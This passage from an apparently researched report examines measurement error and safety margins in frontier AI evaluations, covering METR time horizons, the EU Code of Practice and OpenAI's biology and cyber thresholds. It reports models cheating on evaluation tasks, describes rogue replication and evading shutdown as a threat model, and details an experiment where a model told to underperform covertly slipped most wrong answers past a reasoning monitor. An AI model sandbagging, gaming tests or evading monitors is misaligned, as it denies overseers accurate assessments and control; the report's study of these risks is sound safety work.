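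The drawbacks of a wide margin are an earlier trigger and more false triggers. METR found that the best models' horizons on the new suite had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, a trigger at 8.7 hours comes about five months before the models reach 20 hours, and a trigger at 5.8 hours nearly eight months before. A model with a true horizon of 5 hours would set off the first trigger about 10% of the time and the second about 40%, if each ratio describes the spread of errors in the model's measured horizon.

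### What other reasonable analyses would give

The intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but not from METR's method of analysis. In March 2026, METR published a note on how much the method affects the results, following the discovery that an unnecessary term in the calculation had made every curve too shallow. Removing the term lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The note concentrates on Opus 4.6, which was then closest to the end of the suite.

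| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 h |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Lowest of the reasonable alternative curves | about 8 h |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

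In the third row, giving the model extra successes lowers its horizon by 3 hours, which is counterintuitive. These successes replace occasional failures on very short tasks, where the curve predicts almost certain success. The fit can account for such failures only by making the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, where there are few results to constrain it, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

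The change from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min comes mostly from a few public tasks in AI research. Opus 4.6 solved four of them in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The drop probably results from having so few long tasks. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%.

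Noise in the human times also inflates the longest horizons. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured human times. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times probably have times that are too long, just as the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints tends to owe part of its score to luck.

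To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, saw how far the horizon rose, and extended the trend backwards to zero noise. This method is rough. Adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes changed nothing and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%. METR therefore can't rule out that removing the noise would lower the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 60%.

These alternatives all give estimates within the interval of 5 to 66 hours, but the choice between them can still change a decision. With a trigger at 8.7 hours, Opus 4.6 would require action under METR's standard analysis but not under an analysis of the private tasks alone. The company therefore has to choose its analysis before it tests the model, just as it has to decide beforehand how to treat cheating. Most of the alternatives lower the estimate, so the standard method is the cautious one for a 50% trigger,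 and the company shouldn't raise its trigger because of such uncertain corrections.

For a danger level stated at 80% success, the same problems cause late triggers. Reasonable alternative curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, and correcting for noise might add another 20%. A company whose danger level is an 80% horizon of 4 hours should halve it to 2 hours to allow for bias, then divide again to allow for random error.

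Setting danger levels at 99% success is impractical. One of the method's main authors estimates in an article for METR that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### Outside criticism and METR's answers

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, confirms that the estimates for single models are fragile. The intervals became 14% wider when it took into account that METR knows the human times only roughly. If the intervals widen by 14% on a log scale, a ratio of 2.3 becomes about 2.6 and the trigger falls from 8.7 to 7.7 hours.

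METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, although their failures suggest that the task takes longer than the successful times show. In the post, including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's figures may be too low and a trigger based on them may come too late. Allowing for a 47% bias would lower the trigger to 5.9 hours. METR responds, in the article by the person who developed its method, that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task.

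The other result concerns an error that affects all the human times at once, for example because METR's professionals were unusually fast or slow. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the company used this as a bounding value, it would multiply the two ratios and act at 3.8 hours. It may not need this extra margin, because the error cancels out if its experts chose the 20 hours by looking at METR's tasks and their recorded times. The same error would then affect both the danger level and the measurement. The error doesn't cancel out if the experts were thinking of 20 hours of work in a real company.

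The post is by a pseudonymous author who says AI wrote nearly all the code, so its exact figures need checking. But its main conclusion agrees with METR's own view. These choices changed the rate at which horizons double by less than 10% in every variation.

METR's author likewise defends the suite mainly as a way to measure the trend. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so an error of a factor of two in one model's figure makes little difference to the trend. This is a good defense for measuring how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't help a company that has to decide whether one model has reached a trigger level.

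Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal ratios between time horizons are equal steps in ability. He analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI models, tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Above and below that range, the usual assumption was close to correct. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

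This supports using a ratio when the danger level is many hours. If the danger level is 30 minutes, however, a ratio of 2.3 would put the trigger at 13 minutes, in the flat stretch where a tiny gain in ability can take a model past both the trigger and the danger level. A company with such a low danger level would do better to set its margin in units of ability and then convert the result to minutes.

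Other critics doubt that the hours mean much outside the suite. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. A program can score every task, none involves working with others, and few penalize mistakes. METR accepts much of this. It describes its tasks as cleaner than real work and says the people it timed probably took longer than experts who already knew the project would.

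Data from OpenAI suggest that the difference may be large. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones in October 2026. Their success rate was therefore below half on tasks of a few hours, while METR had already measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on its own suite in the spring. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

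He may be right, but the comparison is rough. OpenAI's success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code, so any single figure depends on the mix of work. In any case, experts should account for such a gap in the danger level rather than in the margin. If they fear a real 20-hour ability, they should set the danger level above 20 hours on METR's scale.

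### When the danger level is off the scale

Since May 2026, METR has marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. A company whose danger level is one working month, or about 167 hours, cannot use the suite, because even with a ratio of 3.4 its trigger would be 49 hours, longer than any task it contains. The curve would still produce estimates, but they would depend on its assumed shape rather than on tasks of that length.

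Nuclear plants had a similar problem when they put setpoints near the end of an instrument's range. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the upper end of the old suite's range by imagining a composite agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 h 35 min without seven tasks that seemed faulty. METR considers both figures biased upwards as estimates of what one agent could achieve, because the composite combines every agent's luckiest results. If a company had set a trigger at 13 hours on that suite, even a very capable model might not have reached it.

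An estimate of "at least 16 hours" is a lower limit, but a company that wants to continue without safeguards needs an upper limit. The published upper end for Mythos Preview is 55 hours, so on this evidence no company with a danger level below 55 hours could declare the model safe. The 55-hour figure also doesn't prove the model safe for a company with a danger level of 167 hours, because nobody has checked the curve beyond 30 hours and the true upper limit could be much higher.

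The cautious course is to treat the top of the reliable range, 16 hours, as the highest possible trigger. A model that reaches that length then requires action, or at least a different kind of test, whatever the danger level. This resembles the bounding value in the nuclear standard, and it will cause false triggers if the danger level is far above 16 hours.

Longer tasks would extend the range, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, because METR pays its professionals at least $50 an hour. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to do one. If he is right, the human times would come from an even smaller and less typical group.

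METR has meanwhile turned to other evidence. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 using five separate tasks over ten working days. One was a limited version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and said that it did not check the model against any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

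Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) and warned that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than humans did.

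Models fail some of these tasks, and an upper limit on the time horizon requires failures. But scorers have to judge whether a newly designed test is useful, so their disagreement, which hardly affects the original suite, becomes a large part of the error.

### The margin for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains the most complete argument about a margin measured in hours. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within the next six months, either by making AI researchers more than ten times as fast or through what METR calls rogue replication. In rogue replication, AI systems acquire money and computers, evade attempts to shut them down, and operate independently of humans.

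The model's 50% horizon was 2 h 42 min, with an interval of 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min. METR had to allow for the error in this figure and for six months of progress. It used the bootstrap to generate many plausible pairs of current horizon and growth rate for OpenAI's models. It also moved each starting point back 60 days, because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally before the release. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons for each future date, which was 13 h 25 min for April 2026.

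That is almost exactly five times the original estimate. November to April is about five months, and the 60-day shift makes it seven. Growth alone would bring the model to 5.4 hours if horizons double every seven months, or to about 9 hours if they double every four, as they had done more recently. Most of the rest of the increase is measurement error.

Other projection methods gave different results, but METR believed that most were below 20 hours. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon was too short to pose either danger. Agents with that horizon would still fail at least half of longer tasks, such as rebuilding a video game from its behaviour alone. METR expected these agents' 80% horizon to be about a quarter of their 50% horizon, so they would also fail more than a fifth of tasks that take a working day.

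METR then explained why such agents could not make researchers ten times as fast. People have to check the code that unreliable agents write, and in at least some areas, reviewing, understanding and correcting code takes a person more than 10% of the time needed to write it. The speed-up in those areas therefore stays below ten times. Rogue replication would require agents to work reliably against police and fraud investigators, but agents of the time made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

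The measurements in this argument are much better supported than the danger level. METR says that a time horizon of 20 hours would not be dangerous, but never says how many hours would be, so nobody can calculate the margin between the projection and the danger level. METR's reasons for judging 20 hours to be too few are plausible, but they rest on experience with weaker agents.

METR tested whether its estimate might be too low. Removing the seven faulty tasks raised it by 28%, to 3 h 28 min. If the projection rose in proportion, it would reach about 17 hours, still below the 20-hour limit. METR had also counted 14 apparently successful attempts as failures because the model had cheated. Accepting those attempts and removing the faulty tasks gave 5 h 15 min, which would raise the projection to 26 hours. METR considered the cheating unambiguous, and it had looked for faults only in failed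 attempts, which biases the corrected estimate upwards. Even so, the 20-hour limit left little room for such errors.

A company that makes the same argument should also commit to one version of the task suite. Two months later, METR enlarged its suite, and the measured horizon of the same GPT-5 model rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. A similar rise would have moved the projection for Codex-Max from 13 h 25 min to almost 21 hours. A danger level of 20 hours therefore corresponds to different abilities on the two suites.

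Some of the argument depended on statements by OpenAI that METR did not verify. For example, OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that it had shared with METR any internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR searched 81 transcripts for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming and found none, but cautioned that it might not have seen such signs even if the model had been doing so.

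The horizons METR later measured for OpenAI's models fit the projection. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, reached about 6 hours, half the figure for Opus 4.6. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.3 hours by the standard method, though METR warned that this result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. Both are below 13 h 25 min, and the GPT-5.6 Sol result came two months after the date of the projection.

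The time horizons of Anthropic's models grew faster. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring, which exceeded the April projection. METR had based its growth rates on OpenAI's models alone and had warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend, so the projection was not wrong. But a regulator who had applied it to the whole industry would have had too small a margin within six months.

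In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Taken literally, their estimate exceeds the tenfold speed-up that METR treats as the danger level for AI research, while the measured pace of progress is far below it. The employees' figure is weak evidence because it comes from informal polls and interviews. Still, the two figures differ so much that anyone who converts "ten times as fast" into a number of hours first has to say whether it refers to the pace of progress or to employees' productivity.

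## What safety frameworks, laws and model reports do about error

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Companies that sign the code's chapter on the most advanced models promise to leave a safety margin, but they choose how large it is.

### The safety margin in the EU Code

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company sets tiers for each serious risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. When the company decides before a release whether the risks are acceptable, it must include a safety margin.

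The margin must suit the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The danger may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the test. The assessment may be wrong, especially if elicitation was weak or similar assessments have been inaccurate. Safeguards may also fail, or people may get around them.

The measure states a principle but gives no number, and most of its examples concern biases. Later improvements and weak elicitation both mean the score is too low. Random error belongs under the second heading, but the measure doesn't mention it, so a company could set a margin for elicitation and later improvements and leave out random error. The phrase about past accuracy comes closest to covering it. A company could follow that phrase by checking how far its earlier scores were from the results of later, larger tests, which would capture random error along with other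 sources of error.

The chapter's glossary does cover all three sources of random error. A company may show that its tests are sound by using large enough samples, measuring statistical power, running tests several times under different conditions, and reporting how well human graders agree. But these are only examples of acceptable evidence, so a company with 20 tasks and a single run could cite something else on the list.

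The reporting rules are stronger. Before a release, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report justifying in detail why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins. An itemised record like the one for the hacking test would meet this requirement well. The public may see much less, because the company has to publish only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

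The report must also contain at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test. Five is too few to check the scoring. If a scorer marks 10% of attempts wrongly, five random attempts will include at least one of its mistakes only 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and should if it wants to estimate scorer error.

### What the companies' own frameworks promise

Company frameworks have included buffers, but to allow for capability growth between tests rather than random error in scores. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic planned to design the tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the danger level.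 Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, also promised early-warning tests with an adequate buffer, but did not specify its size.

Both buffers cover growth between one test and the next. In Anthropic's case, a model's compute could grow fourfold before its next test, which left a factor of 1.5 for every other source of error. Whether that was enough for random error depends on how many points a 1.5-fold increase in compute adds to the test score. If it added 3 points to a hacking score, the remaining buffer would cover less than a third of the 9.7-point margin for a test of 50 exercises.

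The third version of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a company's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests.) Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that give an overall assessment for each danger.

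OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in words. A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI's testers then choose "indicative thresholds", which are scores on particular tests that suggest a model may have reached the level.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the definitions often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored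 54%.

These scores depend partly on the researchers' judgement, and they measure companies' written policies rather than their practice. They also predate the third version of Anthropic's policy. But the researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. Stelling and colleagues also want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly, which is again a concern about growth in capabilities. Even the frameworks' critics have paid little attention to the possibility that a capability score is wrong by chance.

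### Four biology tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a company uses such thresholds. OpenAI ran four tests of whether the model could help a novice with laboratory work, and the table covers three of them. The last column, calculated for this report, subtracts a margin for random error from each threshold. The margin allows a 5% chance of a late trigger and cautiously assumes that repeated runs don't reduce the error.

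| Test | Questions | OpenAI's threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Trigger score with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 26.8% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 71.5% |

The text of the card gives these scores to two decimal places, with no interval and no number of runs. If each of the 108 protocol questions is marked either right or wrong, a single run can produce 40.74% or 41.67%, but not the reported 41.36%. That figure fits 134 correct answers out of 324, which would mean three runs. The card should state the number of runs so that readers don't have to infer it.

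OpenAI found that three of the four tests were above their thresholds and concluded that Astra should "precautionarily be treated as High". A margin for error would not have changed this result, because the virology score is 25 points above its threshold and the protocol score stays just below its trigger even with the margin.

The treatment of refusals matters far more. Astra is trained to decline some dangerous questions, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound on the model's ability. On the 60-question test, this added 16 successes, or almost 27 points, and moved the score from well below the threshold to well above it. Nuclear engineers would call this a bounding value. It is the right choice for a trigger because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly, and someone who misuses the model may find a way past the refusal.

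The thresholds are also uncertain, because they come from small groups of experts. OpenAI's 54% threshold for the protocol test is the 80th percentile of 19 scientists' scores. If those 19 are a random draw from all such scientists, a 95% interval for the true 80th percentile runs from the eighth-best score in the group to the best. The virology threshold rests on 36 experts. A company that defines its danger level this way should allow for error in the experts' results as well as in the model's.

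Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI gives 95% intervals for tests of whether Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), and it dismisses a slightly worse result on hateful images as not statistically significant. In another experiment, researchers asked Astra 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects three times each and reported Wilson intervals. The company therefore knows how to calculate intervals and could easily add them to the scores used to help decide which safeguards a model needs.

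That experiment also showed that a model can deliberately underperform when told to, an error that no confidence interval covers. When the researchers told Astra to underperform, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of those from the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it underperforms on its own. But the 16-point drop is larger than any of the random margins in the table, and the monitor's low detection rate weakens one of the main checks a company could use to show that a model was performing as well as it could.

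### When the yardstick is another model

A company can avoid setting a score by arguing that a new model is no more capable than one it has already judged safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model is the most capable Sonnet yet but doesn't advance the frontier set by the company's Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

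Under the EU Code, a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". This status exempts the company from independent outside testing of the new model. Companies should also allow for measurement errors "by incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin". This is the only place where the Code explicitly ties a safety margin to measurement error.

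The two phrases can conflict. Read alone, the first might let a company dismiss a slightly too high score as noise, while the second requires it to consider that the new model may be better than its score indicates. Together, they are most sensibly read as requiring the upper limit of the difference to be small.

That is difficult to show with a short test. In the earlier comparison on 50 hacking exercises, the margin for a difference was 7.2 points, so a new model that matched the reference model's score could still be that much better. If the reference model's true level is 55%, the new model's might be about 62%, which is above the danger level of 60%.

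Error can also make a new model fail when it is no more capable than the reference. The new model must not score higher on any of the benchmarks, so with no allowance for error, a model exactly as capable as the reference would pass four independent benchmarks only about one time in 16, but would pass two one time in four. The Code therefore gives companies a reason to use fewer benchmarks unless the AI Office specifies how many it expects.

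Small gains could add up from one reference model to the next, as with relative triggers. The Code limits this by requiring that a reference model either was on the market before the Code appeared or has gone through the full risk assessment.

### "Cannot rule out" as a margin in words

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this judgment on evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

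A model is Critical under the framework if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra met the definition. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, the testers made a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it take over a computer through a well-protected browser and gain full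 control of a well-protected operating system.

Neither announcement gives a score at which OpenAI would have acted. But "cannot rule out" works like a margin, because the company acts before it has established that the model is dangerous. The statistical equivalent is acting when the upper limit of the interval reaches the danger level.

The phrase doesn't define the size of that margin. Suppose the danger level were a 60% success rate on flaws like the 20 in the new set. The table shows when a company would have to act under different readings of its rule.

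| Rule | Acts at |
|---|---|
| Act unless 60% can be ruled out with 99% confidence | 7 of 20 |
| Act unless 60% can be ruled out with 95% confidence | 8 of 20 |
| Act unless 60% can be ruled out with 80% confidence | 10 of 20 |
| Act only if a level above 60% is established with 95% confidence | 17 of 20 |

Reversing the burden of proof moves the trigger by nine successes, compared with three for changing the confidence level. A company that says it has "no evidence" that its model has reached a danger level may be using the last rule, under which a model at the danger level almost never triggers action.

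The burden of proof also affects how well companies test. If a company must act unless it can rule out the danger, it has a reason to pay for a better test, because a small or noisy one makes it act earlier. A small test instead protects the company from having to act if action is required only on proof of danger. OpenAI's wording in August creates the better incentive, although a company could still undo that incentive by deciding after the test how much confidence is enough.

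The caution was justified in this case. By OpenAI's account the model was Critical, and the stricter controls were in force 25 days before the company confirmed this. One correct early trigger doesn't show how often such a policy would impose the controls unnecessarily.

The September decision also could not rest on statistics alone, because the definition refers to "many" protected systems, while the published evidence comes from V8, one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge how far the results would apply to other systems, such as hospital networks, and it chose the cautious answer.

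A precautionary classification can also remain in place without anyone checking it. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology but says that laboratory studies of how much its models help people may eventually change that conclusion. The largest such study so far indicates that changing it would be hard.

### A trial with 153 novices

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with practical biology. They assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models from mid-2025. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. Those percentages match 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76.

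With nine successes in total, the comparison is almost uninformative. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. The researchers got a more precise estimate by pooling results across tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Suppose a company had set its danger level at a twofold uplift, meaning that AI doubles a novice's chance of success. The interval contains both 1 (no effect) and 2, so the trial can't show either that the models helped or that they were below the danger level. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the true uplift was above 2.

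The decision again depends on the burden of proof. A company that acts only on proof would do nothing, while one that acts unless it can rule out a twofold uplift with 95% confidence would add safeguards.

For a trial of this size, the margin is a factor of 1.7, so the trigger would be an estimated uplift of about 1.18, and the measured 1.4 is above it. But AI that gave no help would also exceed 1.18 in about 31% of such trials. The researchers would have needed about 360 people to have only a 5% chance of crossing the trigger if the AI gave no uplift and a 5% chance of staying below it if the AI doubled performance. If the company cared about the whole sequence and not a typical task, it would need more than 600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

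The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold uplift on a typical task, but weak evidence about a twofold one. It provides no direct evidence about newer models. Newspapers and companies could easily misread the headline result as evidence that AI doesn't help. A company that wanted to use such a trial to lift its precautions would need a larger one, and would probably have released a more capable model by the time the larger trial finished.

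### Does the whole body of evidence make noise unimportant?

Companies can object that they never base a decision on a single score. They combine several benchmarks with expert tests, outside reviews and experience from earlier models, so an error of a few points in one result seldom changes the decision. OpenAI's two decisions on Astra support this. A margin would not have changed the biology decision, and the other decision involved a working attack on a protected browser, which can be confirmed without a confidence interval.

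Averaging several tests reduces random error, but by less when their errors are correlated. If five tests each have a standard error of 6 points and their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 2.7 points. When one team runs all the tests on one model, the errors tend to be correlated, and with a correlation of 0.5 the average has a standard error of 4.6 points.

Combined evidence is also much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it isn't, because one successful attack proves that an attack is possible but a failed attempt proves little. Even if a company relies on expert opinion to declare a model safe, it has to answer statistical questions about how many attempts failed, on how many different targets, and how hard it tried.

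*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical post on an online forum, describes how Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of autonomy that would require the company's next tier of safeguards. With one experimental scaffold, the model sped up a task 427-fold, exceeding the task's 100-fold threshold. According to the post, the decision then rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on general impressions.

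A survey of 16 people also has a large random error. Even if all 16 had said the model fell short, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar employees who disagreed would be 17%. The 16 also worked for the same company and used the same model, so they could all be wrong in the same way. Anthropic may well have been right about Opus 4.6, since a speed-up on one task is a narrow measure of autonomy. The post credits the company with openly describing a "gray zone" in which it could no longer simply rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. But in its overall judgement, Anthropic replaced a score above the threshold with evidence that outsiders can't reproduce.

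If a company never states its margin, nobody can tell whether it left one. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether it kept its promises. They accept that some discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain. But a company under commercial pressure can use that discretion to dismiss a high score as noise and accept a low one without question.

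California's SB-53 may encourage companies to write vague safety frameworks. It requires large AI developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company that promises to act at a score of 50.3% can be shown to have broken its promise, which is mostly impossible if it promises only to take appropriate measures. Regulators who want numbers would have to require them of every company, because otherwise the most precise company would carry the most legal risk.

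A developer can give a useful warning about uncertainty without putting a number on it. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed one of its assessments to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. That is an honest reason for more caution, but Anthropic gave no scale, so a reader can't tell how much the uncertainty grew or how much more would have changed the company's plans.

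A company can state a margin and still use judgement. It could publish a trigger score for each main test and promise to act when a model reaches it, while staying free to act earlier on other evidence. To overrule a triggered test, it would have to publish its reasons and let an outside evaluator examine them. METR's projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also combined numbers and judgement, and METR published both, so readers could recalculate the result with different assumptions. OpenAI could do the same for its biology tests by adding to the table of scores the number of runs, an interval, and how many of the four tests have to exceed their thresholds before it treats a model as High.
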